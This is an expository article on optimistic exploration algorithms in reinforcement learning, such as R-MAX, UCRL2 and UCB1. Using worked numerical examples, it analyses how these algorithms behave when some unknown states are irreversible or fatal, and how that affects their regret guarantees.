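# Optimism in the face of uncertainty when some unknown states are fatal

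## Exploration, optimism and states with no way back

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a rule for making decisions while still learning how the world works. The learner chooses the action whose value is highest under the most favourable model the data still allow. It therefore treats an untried action as about as good as it could plausibly be, and so tries it. The rule comes from statistics and from reinforcement learning, the part of computer science that deals with learning by trial and error, and many of reinforcement learning's best-understood algorithms are based on it. But some actions have consequences that no later action can reverse, and the rule draws the learner towards untried actions of this kind too.

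### The learner and its world

A reinforcement learner has to act to find out what its actions do. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, contrasted this with supervised learning, where a program learns from examples labeled with the right answers. The reinforcement learner observes its immediate reward and its next state, but is not told which action would have been best in the long run.

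The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, a very small ski area could have two states, the summit and the base. From the summit, a skier can take the marked run, which gives a reward of 0.6 and ends at the base. From the base, she can take the lift back up, which gives no reward. Each move takes one time step. Both moves here have certain outcomes, but an MDP also allows for chance, so the same run might give 0.7 one day and 0.5 the next.

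A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, such as "marked run from the summit, lift from the base". The value of a policy is the total reward the learner can expect from following it. Since an endless sum may be infinite, theorists often discount the future by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the skier's policy has a value of 0.6 + 0.81 × 0.6 + 0.81² × 0.6 + ..., or about 3.2, from the summit. Kaelbling and colleagues mention several interpretations of γ, including an interest rate and the probability of living another step. The other common measure is the long-run average reward, here 0.3 per step. The choice of measure can change which action is best. In one example from Kaelbling and colleagues, the first of three actions is best if only the next five steps count, the second is best with γ = 0.9 (59.0 against 58.5 for the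 third), and the third is best on the long-run average.

Regret is how much less reward a learner collects than it would have by acting optimally from the start. Suppose the ski area has a second marked run that gives a reward of 0.5. A skier who takes it ten times before settling on the better one has a regret of 1. Her regret stays at 1 from then on.

### Traps, and worlds without them

If we add an unmarked run from the summit into a valley with no lift, the valley is a trap, a set of states from which the learner can no longer reach the rest of the environment. A trap isn't necessarily bad. If the valley has a hut that gives a reward of 0.5 per step, a skier who ends up there does better than one who keeps skiing. A fatal state is a trap in which the agent gets the worst outcome forever or can no longer act, which is roughly the valley without the hut. A skier stuck there with zero reward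 adds 0.3 to her regret at every step, or 30 over 100 steps and 300 over 1,000.

An MDP is communicating if, for every pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other. The ski area is communicating only if the valley is left out. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed measuring how well connected an MDP is by its diameter, which is the expected number of steps the fastest policy takes between the two states hardest to connect. If wind limits the lift to running on one step in twenty, at random, the skier waits twenty steps on average and the two-state ski area has a diameter of 20. If the only way from the valley back to the summit is a footpath of 500 steps, the diameter is at least 500, and if there is no path, it is infinite.

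The diameter works as a price list for mistakes. A learner who explores may wander into a bad part of the MDP, Auer, Jaksch and Ortner reasoned, and need about as many steps as the diameter to get out again, losing up to one unit of reward on each. That is why they thought a finite diameter necessary for any interesting limit on regret. (Several of the authors below write "ergodic" where this text has "communicating". Auer, Jaksch and Ortner keep "ergodic" for a stronger condition, that every policy eventually reaches every state, including a foolish one.)

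Regret is measured from the start, so it counts the reward an agent loses by falling into a trap. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that some other criteria require only that an agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it then is. An agent in a trap meets these criteria, since the best policy from there would do just as poorly.

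### Where the principle came from

Optimism developed in settings without fatal states, such as the multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and wants to earn as much as possible over a series of pulls. It is equivalent to an MDP with a single state. In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, the machines require no deposit, and a bad choice wastes only a pull.

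Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, approached this problem with upper confidence bounds. An upper confidence bound is the highest average payout that a machine could plausibly have, given its record so far. Their rule keeps track of a leader, the machine with the best estimated average among those pulled a fair number of times, and considers the others in turn. If the upper bound of the machine being considered is at least the leader's estimated average, the rule pulls that machine. Otherwise it pulls the leader. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Lai and Robbins with the optimism principle.

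They thought clinical trials, with several treatments of unknown efficacy and a long sequence of patients, were a worthier setting than gambling. A bad treatment can irreversibly harm a patient, but the learner in this model is the trial, which still has every treatment available for the next patient.

Later versions are simpler. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) analysed a rule called UCB1, which always pulls the machine with the highest index. For rewards between 0 and 1, a machine's index is its average reward so far plus √(2 ln n / m), where n is the total number of pulls and m is the number of pulls of that machine. Suppose that after 100 pulls, machine A has been pulled 90 times and averages 0.6, while machine B has been pulled 10 times and averages 0.4. A's index is 0.92 and B's is 1.36, so the rule pulls B despite its lower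 average. If B keeps averaging 0.4, its index drops below A's after 25 more pulls and the rule returns to A.

Researchers in reinforcement learning also used this bias in problems with many states. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, list several earlier examples, including Leslie Kaelbling's interval method of 1993, which ranks actions by the upper end of a confidence interval, and the exploration bonus in Richard Sutton's Dyna system of 1990. People regarded the bias as useful but ad hoc, and one textbook called it a "simple trick". Brafman and Tennenholtz set out to justify it with an algorithm that plans as though every unfamiliar action gave the maximum reward. They proved that such an agent always either gets near-optimal reward or learns efficiently. UCRL2, the algorithm of Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, extended confidence bounds to whole MDPs.

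*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) states the principle in a general form that isn't specific to slot machines. The decision-maker constructs the set of environments consistent with the data, finds the most favourable one, and makes the decision that would be optimal there.

### Why hopeful errors correct themselves

A deliberate bias can help an agent learn because overestimating an action has very different consequences from underestimating it.

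The first possible error is to underestimate an option. Machine A pays out on 60% of pulls and machine B on 80%. A learner pulls each once, then always pulls the one with the better average. With probability 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%, A pays on its first pull and B does not. The learner then never pulls B again, because B's average stays at zero and A's stays above zero. It loses 0.2 payouts per pull on average, and none of its later observations can reveal the loss.

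By contrast, a learner that overestimates an option will try it and get evidence that corrects the estimate. In the UCB1 example, the overestimate of machine B lasted 25 pulls and the learner lost about 5 units of reward, if the averages are right. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the intuition for MDPs that the learner has nothing to regret if its optimism was well placed.

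*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) summarises the argument precisely: the loss from an optimistic choice never exceeds the width of its confidence interval. Suppose the true value of every action lies between its lower and upper bounds. The optimist picks the action with the highest upper bound, so that bound is at least as high as the best action's true value. The chosen action's true value is at least its own lower bound. The gap between the best action's value and the chosen one's is therefore at most the distance between the chosen action's two bounds. Every further trial narrows that distance, so the learner either does well or learns something that improves its next choice.

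### When the correction comes too late

The argument for optimism assumes that the learner can choose again after a disappointing result. In a trap, the learner finds out immediately and unambiguously that it was too optimistic, but it can't use that information because it can't leave.

The skier at the summit has never taken the unmarked run. In the most favourable model consistent with her data, it gives a reward of 1 and ends at the base. With γ = 0.9, skiing it repeatedly would then be worth about 5.3, compared with 3.2 for the marked run, so an optimistic skier takes it. If the run in fact gives no reward and ends in the fatal valley, she loses the 3.2 she would have had from the marked run. Her confidence interval ran from 0 to 5.3, so her loss is still within its width, as the inequality requires. But the inequality doesn't protect her, because an interval that wide allows her to lose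 all her future reward.

If these are the only two possibilities, the unmarked run has the higher expected value only when the chance of the valley is below 40%. Under optimism, she ignores that chance and takes the run as long as the data have not ruled out the good case.

Defenders of optimism can fairly answer that no learner starting from ignorance could do much better. Brafman and Tennenholtz discuss a state in which one action is right and every other action leads to a very poor state. They argue that an agent without prior knowledge can find the right action only by trying the others and comparing, so it can learn to behave well only in states it can visit many times. They concede that their results are mainly interesting where every state can be reached from every other. They also score a policy by its reward from the worst starting state. In a world with a fatal state that gives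 no reward, every policy therefore scores zero, and their guarantee holds only trivially.

The defence is right that ignorance is the root cause of the danger, but optimism adds to the danger by leading the learner to try actions because it knows little about them. Suppose there are a hundred untried actions, each with an independent 1% chance of being fatal. A learner that sticks with the first tolerable one has about a 1% chance of dying. A learner that tries all hundred, because each might be the best, has about a 63% chance of dying (1 − 0.99^100).

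How much this matters depends on how common traps are, and nearly all physical systems have them. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, describe how a novice learns to fly a radio-controlled helicopter. The pilot slowly spins up the blades until the helicopter barely lifts off, sets it straight back down, and repeats this a few times. The pilot then tries the roll, pitch and yaw controls while staying low enough to land safely by shutting the helicopter down. Similarly, a driver who wants to get good at driving on snow first drives slowly to a wide open space, and skiers avoid slopes that end in a valley without a lift (the valley in the ski area example above comes from the same paper).

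An R-max-style algorithm has no such habits. It adds a bonus as large as the maximum possible reward to every transition it has little data on, and when it is first learning to fly a helicopter, those transitions include full stick deflection at height. After a crash, the helicopter cannot recover on its own. An engineer with spare parts can repair it, or a simulator can restart the flight, but in both cases something outside the learner makes the world communicating again.

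Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers present reachability as "a harmless technical assumption" when it rarely holds in problems of practical interest. Most physical systems, they write, would break before they could be reasonably explored. Even careful flying leaves a tiny chance of an unlucky sequence of events that wrecks the machine, so a strict reading of the definition excludes nearly every real device. Cohen and colleagues draw what seems an apt comparison with assumptions about noise. An algorithm designed for noise with a convenient distribution often fails only slightly when the real noise has a different one. An algorithm designed on the assumption that every mistake is recoverable may fail catastrophically, because it ignores the possibility of catastrophe.

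Researchers have responded to the objection in different ways. Some confine their claims to worlds where any error does only limited harm. Moldovan and Abbeel keep the exploration bonus but allow only policies from which the learner can, with high enough probability, return to its starting state. Related methods restrict the learner to a known-safe set, meaning states or actions that are safe under every plausible model. A Bayes-optimal learner weights each hypothesis, including the hypothesis that an action is fatal, and maximizes expected value over all of them, counting the value of what each action would teach it. Posterior sampling draws a single model at random from the same beliefs and acts on it for a while. Other agents ignore reward and seek only information. Some learners leave dangerous exploration to a mentor, a person or system they can ask to choose an action for them.

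## How optimistic algorithms value an action they have never tried

An agent can either take a familiar action that gives a reward of 0.5 per step or pull a lever that nobody has pulled before. The lever either gives a reward of 1 per step forever or kills the agent, which then receives 0 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward of r per step is worth r/(1 − 0.99), or 100r, so the familiar action is worth 50 and the lever is worth either 100 or 0. An optimistic agent has no data to rule out the good outcome, so it values the lever at 100 and pulls it.

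Three well-known designs all value an untried action without using the probability of death, but they differ in how the agent's estimate changes as it gains experience.

### R-MAX and its fictitious state

R-MAX, the algorithm of Brafman and Tennenholtz, starts with a complete but made-up model of the world. Besides the real states, the model contains a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward, Rmax, at every step and has no exit. Initially, every action in every real state also gives Rmax and leads to the fictitious state with certainty. The agent computes the best policy for this model and follows it until it has learned something new or a fixed number of steps has passed.

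*Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) analysed a version with discounting. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has no prior information, an untried action starts with a value of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for the lever.

One trial doesn't dispel the fiction. After the first pull, Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm records the reward it received, but the model still sends the agent to the fictitious state. Suppose the first pull pays nothing and does no harm. With our discount factor, the lever is now worth 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the agent pulls it again. The model adopts the observed transition frequencies only after K₁ trials, where

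K₁ = max(⌈(4NT·Rmax/ε)³⌉, ⌈−6 ln³(δ/(6Nk²))⌉) + 1.

Here N is the number of states, k is the number of actions, ε is the tolerated error and δ is the tolerated probability of failure. T is roughly the number of steps the best policy needs to get close to its long-run average. Even a tiny problem with N = 2, T = 10, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.1 requires about 512 million trials of each action (for any ordinary δ). Anyone implementing the algorithm would choose a much smaller threshold, but the algorithm would still treat an action tried fewer times than that as leading to paradise.

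The k² is there because R-MAX also works in two-player games. The agent plans for the worst its opponent could do in the familiar parts of a game, but assumes that it will get Rmax in the unfamiliar parts.

### Bonuses that shrink with experience

Confidence bonuses replace R-MAX's abrupt switch with a gradual one. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, extend the use of upper confidence bounds from slot machines to MDPs. One variant, MBIE-EB, simply adds an exploration bonus. The usual bonus is β/√n, which gives

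Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + β/√n(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s, a) max Q(s′, a′).

Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, R̂ and T̂ are the estimated reward and transition probabilities, n is the number of trials so far, and β sets the strength of the bonus. The sum is over possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The bonus is infinite at n = 0, so the algorithm needs a separate starting value. Strehl and Littman use 1/(1 − γ), which again makes the lever worth 100.

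The bonus works well on harmless options. Suppose the agent also has a button that always gives a reward of 0.2 and has no other effect. The agent has taken the familiar action 10,000 times, and β is 1. The familiar action scores 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51 per step, while the button scores 0.2 + 1/√n after n presses. After 10 presses the button scores 0.516, but after 11 it scores 0.502 and the agent goes back to the familiar action. The 11 presses earned 3.3 less reward than the familiar action would have.

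Azar, Osband and Munos later proved a tighter limit on regret than UCRL2's for an optimistic version of value iteration, in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Value iteration is the standard technique of repeatedly applying an equation like the one above until the values settle.

### UCRL2 and the best plausible model

UCRL2 keeps a set of plausible MDPs and plans in the best of them. In the version that Auer and colleagues give, a model with mean rewards r̃ and transition probabilities p̃ is plausible if, for every state and action,

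|r̃ − r̂| ≤ √(7 log(2SAt/δ) / (2 max{1, N})) and

‖p̃ − p̂‖₁ ≤ √(14 S log(2At/δ) / max{1, N}).

The hats mark estimates from the data. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, t is the current step, N is now the number of times the action has been tried, and δ is again a probability of failure. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and this sum is at most 2.

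For the lever, suppose there are three states (at work, rich and dead) and two actions, with t = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. Before the first pull, the limits are 6.6 for the reward and 21.8 for the transition probabilities. These limits rule out nothing, because a reward between 0 and 1 can't be off by more than 1, and the transition probabilities can't be off by more than 2 in total. The transition limit falls below 2 only at the 119th pull. Until then, the set includes a model in which the lever is certain to make the agent rich, whatever happened on the earlier pulls.

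UCRL2 then chooses the model and the policy together. For each action, it ranks the possible next states by value. It adds half the permitted distance to the probability of the best state and subtracts the same amount from the others, starting with the worst. Suppose records from other machines show that an action led to riches 10% of the time, to nothing in particular 60%, and to death 30%. If the permitted distance is 0.6, the planner assumes a 40% chance of riches, a 60% chance of nothing in particular, and no chance of death, because the worst outcome loses probability first.

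The same procedure prevents UCRL2 from planning with a model that contains a trap. The permitted distance is always greater than zero, so every state in the optimistic model has some chance of leading directly to the best state. If the agent falls into a pit where it can still act, and tries each of its two actions 500,000 times without getting out, the permitted distance at t = 1,000,000 is about 0.039. The model therefore still gives each attempt a 2% chance of success, and the agent expects to be out in about 51 steps. Expecting to escape is reasonable in the communicating MDPs that Auer and colleagues assume.

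### The depth of the loss

If death instead gives a reward of −30 per step, the lever's bad outcome is worth −3,000 instead of 0, but its good outcome is still worth 100, so the optimist still values the lever at 100 and pulls it. It would do the same if the reward were −30 million per step. The optimist considers only the best case, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent would weigh the loss by its probability.

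These algorithms assume rewards between 0 and a known maximum, so a designer would first have to rescale the problem. Adding 30 to every reward and dividing by 31 puts death at 0, the familiar action at 0.984 and the lever's good outcome at 1. The algorithm then values the familiar action at 98.4 and the lever still at 100. This scale shows how bad the bet is, because the agent risks 98.4 to gain 1.6.

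Auer and colleagues note that their upper limits on regret grow in proportion to the range of rewards. The penalty for death widens that range from 1 to 31, so the limits are 31 times higher, but the agent is just as willing to pull the lever.

A larger penalty for death has a perverse effect on how the agent values actions it has already tried. Confidence intervals have to be wider when rewards can vary more, so β should grow from 1 to 31. The familiar action then scores 0.81 per step and the button scores 0.2 + 31/√n. As a result, the agent presses the harmless button 2,583 times before giving up on it, instead of 11 times. The larger penalty still does nothing to keep the agent from the lever.

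Some optimistic algorithms also calculate a lower bound on each action's value, called a pessimistic value, but don't use it to choose actions. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2026) analyses one such algorithm, LSVI-UCB++, which chooses actions by their optimistic values and uses the pessimistic values to help estimate how noisy the data are.

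The usual way of scoring these algorithms also doesn't measure how bad a mistake is. Strehl and colleagues count the steps on which an agent's policy is worse than the best available one by more than ε, and they say that they place no limit on how poorly it acts on those steps. A fatal pull of the lever counts as just one bad step, because once the agent is dead, every policy available to it is equally good.

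### Adding up small risks

An optimistic agent in a large world faces many gambles like the lever. In the earlier example of a hundred untried actions with a 1% hazard each, an agent that tried them all had about a 37% chance of surviving. The chance of surviving k actions with a hazard of p each is (1 − p)^k, which is close to e^(−kp) when p is small. At 1% each, the agent's chance of survival drops below one half after 69 actions.

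Risk accumulates in the same way when the agent repeats a single action. If an action kills on one trial in a thousand, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand trials. The chance is the same if it has to try a hundred such actions ten times each. R-MAX's threshold was meant to ensure accurate estimates, but when actions can be fatal, it also determines how many times the agent risks its life. With the 512 million trials from the formula, even a one-in-a-million chance of death per trial would make survival practically impossible.

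The agent gets no warning of this from experience, because it cannot learn from an outcome that kills it. However dangerous an action is, an agent that has tried it and is still choosing has observed a death rate of zero. Even a hundred safe trials are weak evidence, since an agent has about a 5% chance of surviving a hundred trials of an action that kills 3% of the time. A cautious statistician would therefore allow for a death rate of nearly 3%, while an optimist would assume the most favourable rate, zero.

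The 37% chance of survival assumes that the hazards are independent and that the agent tries every action. If a single hidden fact made either all hundred actions fatal or none of them, with a 1% chance that all were fatal, the agent would survive with probability 99%. Now suppose each action has a 1% chance of being fatal and a separate 1% chance of giving the maximum reward forever. An agent that finds the maximum has no reason to look further, so its chance of dying falls from 63% to about 43%.

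An agent also avoids any action whose upper bound is too low. For this reason, Strehl and colleagues' limit on the number of bad steps R-MAX takes grows with the number of state-action pairs whose initial value is at least the optimal value minus ε, and the other pairs don't count towards it. Good prior information reduces the number of pairs that count, which makes the agent safer.

### The least known actions and the most dangerous ones

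A count-based bonus depends on how often the agent has tried an action, not on what is likely to happen. If one untried lever has a 50% chance of being fatal and another has a 1% chance, the optimist values both at 100 and has no preference between them. So I think it is wrong to conclude from the earlier lever example that optimism picks the actions most likely to be catastrophic.

Rao and Whiteson criticize this indifference for a different reason. They argue that R-MAX performs poorly in practice because the agent has no basis for choosing among the actions in a state until it has learned about them, so its early exploration there is random.

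An optimistic agent can avoid a danger if it has enough data about it. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 per step but kills the agent 2% of the time, and the agent has extensive records from other machines that used it. The action is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or about 34. With this much data the bonus is negligible, so the agent prefers the familiar action, which is worth 50. The same agent would pull a lever that is certain to kill it if it had no data on that lever.

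Optimistic algorithms do favour dangerous actions when those actions tend to be the untried ones. Imagine a chemical plant with 100 valve settings, 5 of which burst the main vessel. The operators recognised those 5 and never used them, and they also never tried 15 harmless ones. An optimistic algorithm that learns from their logs will start with the 20 untried settings, as long as none of the others gives the maximum reward. Its first choice has a 25% chance of bursting the vessel, compared with 5% for a setting picked at random from all 100. Trying all 20 would certainly burst the vessel. If the operators had instead left 20 settings untried at random, there would be a 32% chance that all 20 were harmless.

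Untried actions can also be safer than the ones in the data. Operators who earn bonuses for output might always run the plant close to its limits, leaving the gentle settings out of the logs. An optimistic algorithm would then start with the safest settings. Whether optimism is especially dangerous therefore depends on why the data are missing, which visit counts don't show.

### When an optimist stays away

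An optimistic algorithm can still avoid a lever it has never pulled. It judges the lever by its highest value under any plausible model, and chooses the familiar action, worth 50, if that value is below 50. If every plausible model predicts death, for example, the lever's highest value is 0.

Prior knowledge can stop an optimistic agent from trying an action. Strehl and colleagues let the designer supply an "admissible heuristic", an initial value for each action that must be at least as high as its true optimal value. A designer who knows that the lever can't yield a reward of more than 0.4 per step can start it at 40, and the agent will never pull it. The agent would pull it if the starting value were 60. A warning about the lever changes the agent's choice only if it rules out every outcome better than what the agent already has. Knowing that the lever is probably fatal isn't enough, because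 100 remains the only valid upper bound as long as the good outcome is possible.

Evidence from similar cases can also lower the lever's value. Suppose the agent has records of other agents that pulled identical levers and died every time, and it treats these records as its own trials. Under the UCRL2 limits from before, the best plausible chance of riches is half the permitted distance. If death is worth 0, the lever's value drops below 50 once that distance is less than 1, which takes 475 deaths. An ordinary 95% binomial bound would need only five, after which the chance of riches could be at most about 45%. UCRL2's limits are much wider because they have to hold for all states, actions and times at once.

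Few levers are identical, so an agent needs a rule for deciding which past experiences are relevant to a new lever. In the linear methods that Zhang and colleagues study, a list of numerical features, φ, describes each state and action. The bonus is β√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), where the matrix Σ summarises the features the agent has already seen. For example, suppose Σ starts as the identity matrix and the agent pulls 10,000 levers with features (1, 0). If we ignore the algorithm's weighting for noise, a new lever with the same features gets a bonus of only about 0.01β, even though the agent has never pulled it. A lever with features (0, 1) gets the full β, and one with features (0.8, 0.6) gets about 0.6β.

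This protects the agent if the 10,000 levers were deadly, because it will avoid a new one that resembles them. But if they gave high rewards, the agent will pull a deadly lever that looks the same. The mistake comes from its features, which don't distinguish the deadly lever from the others, rather than from its optimism.

An agent that cannot generalize can learn that a cliff is dangerous only by stepping off it. Moldovan and Abbeel note that researchers usually treat uncertainty about different parts of an MDP as independent because this makes the computation easier. Their method allows the uncertainties to be correlated, and they tested it on simulated Martian terrain among other problems. They call the ability to learn about states and actions before visiting them "critical for safety".

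Agents based on neural networks often can't count visits in any useful way, so some measure ignorance by disagreement. Tosatto, D’Eramo and colleagues, in *Exploration Driven by an Optimistic Bellman Equation*, train an ensemble of M value estimates and combine them as

Q = R + (1/η) log((1/M) Σ exp(ηγVₘ)),

where Vₘ is estimate m of the value of what comes next, and η sets the degree of optimism. If all the estimates agree, the bonus is zero. Suppose there are ten estimates, η is 0.1 and the immediate reward is 0. If all ten predict death, the lever is worth 0 and the agent stays away. If nine predict death and one predicts riches worth 100, the lever is worth about 76 and the agent pulls it. Changing the nine predictions from 0 to −3,000 lowers the result by less than 0.01. Only when η is close to zero does the formula approach a plain average, in which the nine bad predictions count in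 full.

The set of plausible models also depends on technical choices that designers may make for convenience. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) examined agents that use Bayesian neural networks to estimate values. Designers usually give these networks a Gaussian prior, but the weights of networks trained on 18 benchmark environments had heavier tails than a Gaussian. Agents also tended to perform better when they understated their uncertainty, which in theory should not help if the prior and the likelihood are correct.

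According to van der Vaart and colleagues, bounds that are too loose make an agent repeat a poor action too often, while bounds that are too tight are potentially "more catastrophic" because the agent may never try the best action. That ranking makes sense for slot machines, but not for the lever with the large penalty for death. There, the agent can lose 3,050 if the bound is too loose, but misses a gain of at most 50 if it is too tight.

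## Guarantees for optimism where every mistake can be undone

Auer and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward UCRL2 loses in a communicating MDP, where the learner can always get back from a bad state to a good one. They never claimed that the algorithm would survive fatal states. That is the most direct reply to the objection about such states, and the guarantee is correct under its assumption.

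### The limit on UCRL2's regret

In an MDP with S states, A actions, diameter D and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ)).

This guarantee holds for every starting state and every number of steps T above 1. The total loss grows roughly with the square root of T, so the average loss per step tends to zero.

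The proof extends the argument that an optimistic learner never loses more than the width of a confidence interval. UCRL2 keeps each policy until the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled. As long as the true MDP is among the plausible ones, the learner's loss while following a policy is at most the difference between the reward the optimistic model predicts and the reward the policy actually earns, plus a small computing error.

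Most of that gap comes from wrong transition probabilities, and the diameter D limits their effect. A learner that ends up in an unexpected state loses at most the difference in value between the best and worst states, which is at most D in the optimistic model. If the difference were larger, the learner could travel from the worst state to the best one in D steps, miss at most D units of reward on the way, and still do better than the supposedly optimal plan.

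A step taken after N earlier trials of the same action therefore adds at most about D · √(14S ln(2AT/δ)/N) to the regret. Because this limit shrinks as 1/√N, the limits for 10,000 trials of an action add up to only about 200 times the limit for the first. The sum of 1/√N over all T steps is largest when the learner spreads its trials evenly over all S × A state-action pairs, and it then grows in proportion to √(SAT). Multiplying this sum by the other factors gives the bound.

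### A world with twenty states

Suppose D = 10, S = 20, A = 4 and δ = 0.05. No learner can lose more than T units of reward in T steps, so the bound is informative only once it drops below T. This happens when T exceeds 6,800² × 4 × ln(T/0.05), at about 4.7 billion steps, which would take 148 years at one decision per second. The guaranteed average loss drops below 0.1 per step only after about 556 billion steps.

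The bound of 4.7 billion steps tells us very little about how quickly UCRL2 actually learns its way around twenty states. The figure is the product of D²S²A (160,000), the squared constant 34² (1,156) and a logarithm of about 25. The constant comes from adding up inequalities that are unlikely all to be tight at once, and the bound has to cover the worst MDP of this size. Auer and colleagues also proved that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) in some MDP, but their proof requires at least ten actions, so it doesn't cover this case.

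Experimenters sometimes use narrower confidence intervals than the theory requires. In *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) shrank them to 5% of their theoretical width for one test problem and to 1% for another. With such narrow intervals, an optimistic learner stops exploring much sooner, but the theoretical guarantee no longer applies.

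Theorists have since improved the bound, partly by replacing the diameter with the bias span, which is the largest difference in long-run total reward between any two starting states. The bias span is never larger than the diameter and can be far smaller. For example, if the hardest state to leave takes 1,000 steps to escape but gives a reward of 0.45 per step, against an optimal average of 0.5, starting there reduces total reward by about 50 rather than 1,000.

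Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, gave the first tractable algorithm whose regret grows at the best possible rate, √(span × SAT), without requiring the span in advance. But Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, calculate that the guarantee for this algorithm reaches that rate only after span¹⁰ × S⁴⁰ × A²⁰ steps. In our small world with a span of 10, that is about 10⁷⁴ steps. Zamir, Zurek and Chen's own algorithm needs 320,000 steps if the span is known and 3.2 million if it isn't. All three figures leave out constants and logarithms.

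Some of this difference is provably unavoidable. If the learner knows the span, the early part of the regret can grow in proportion to it, but otherwise it must grow with the square of the span. A learner that doesn't know how much reward it can lose by entering a bad state incurs extra regret finding out, even when it can leave every state.

### As the diameter grows

With a diameter of 1,000 instead of 10, the UCRL2 bound drops below T only after about 64 trillion steps, and with an infinite diameter it never does. The proof also fails in the infinite case because the learner can no longer travel from the worst state to the best one, so nothing limits the difference in value between them.

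After a fatal step, a learner loses a constant amount of reward at every later step. Suppose the best policy receives a reward of 0.5 per step and a learner has a 1% chance of dying early on. Deaths alone then add 0.005 per step to its expected regret. The total eventually exceeds any bound proportional to √T. It exceeds 10√T, for example, after 4 million steps.

The diameter can also be infinite without a trap, if the list of states includes some that the learner can never reach. In an example from Fruit and colleagues, a simulated taxi has 500 states, one for each combination of taxi position, passenger position and destination, but 100 of these can never arise. The optimistic algorithm gave these 100 states the maximum reward and a small chance of being reachable. It kept trying to reach them, and its regret grew linearly.

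Their modified algorithm, TUCRL, stops trying to reach an unseen state through an action once it has tried that action more than about √(t/SA) times by step t. In the world with twenty states, that is 112 times after a million steps. TUCRL's regret grew much more slowly than the original algorithm's. Fruit and colleagues write that TUCRL can explore efficiently in any finite MDP, but they also assume that the learner can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. That assumption rules out every trap the learner could fall into, so TUCRL solves only the problem of unreachable states.

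Another way to get a guarantee is to measure regret differently. Zamir and colleagues also study γ-regret, which compares the reward at each step with (1 − γ) times the best value available from the learner's current state. Sublinear bounds on γ-regret don't require a communicating MDP. The agent that gave up 0.5 per step to pull a deadly lever has a γ-regret of 0.5 on that step and zero on every later step.

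### Whether a bounded loss is acceptable

In a communicating MDP, the loss from any one mistake is finite, partly because the model caps rewards. Widening the range of rewards to allow for worse accidents raises the bound on total loss in proportion. The bound still becomes informative only after 4.7 billion steps. Until then, it is no tighter than assuming the maximum loss at every step, however large that loss is.

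The bound also covers only losses that appear in the reward. For example, suppose a delivery robot is rewarded for the number of parcels it delivers. It tries an unfamiliar shortcut, knocks over a pedestrian, breaking their hip, and recovers within a minute. Its regret includes about a minute of lost deliveries but not the pedestrian's injury.

Adding a penalty for injuries would help, but the choice of states matters too. If the state includes whether someone has been permanently injured, no policy leads back from an injury to a state without it, so the MDP is not communicating. The same street satisfies the assumption if the designer leaves injuries out of the state. I don't think a regret bound is much of an answer to the objection when the MDP is communicating because its designer left out the things that can't be undone.

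Even fully reversible mistakes can be unacceptable. A quasi-trap is a state that the learner can leave, but only by losing so much reward that over a short period the state is effectively a trap. Suppose nineteen of our twenty states are within ten steps of each other, and the last is a pit that takes 1,000 steps to leave and gives no reward. Because the diameter is a maximum, it is now at least 1,000, and the regret bound is at least 100 times higher, however well connected the other nineteen states are.

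One fall loses at most 1,000 units of reward, so this may exaggerate the danger, but UCRL2 can fall more than once. After a million steps, it needs about 1,300 trials of an action to rule out a model in which the action always leads straight to the best state. A learner that fell into the pit that many times would spend 1.3 million steps climbing out. Using the bias span doesn't help much here, because each fall into a pit without reward still loses about 500 units when the optimal average reward is 0.5.

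Losing 1.3 million steps is a small loss for a learner that will run for a billion, but ten falls use up the entire run of a learner that has only 10,000 steps. A sensible designer would treat a bad enough quasi-trap as a real trap, and reserve optimism for situations where mistakes can be corrected in a few steps.

### Putting harm in a separate account

A designer can also limit harm directly instead of including it in the reward. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) studies learners that must maximize reward while keeping the long-run average of a second quantity, such as a safety score, above a threshold. "Weakly communicating" means that the learner can travel between any two states, except for some states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy.

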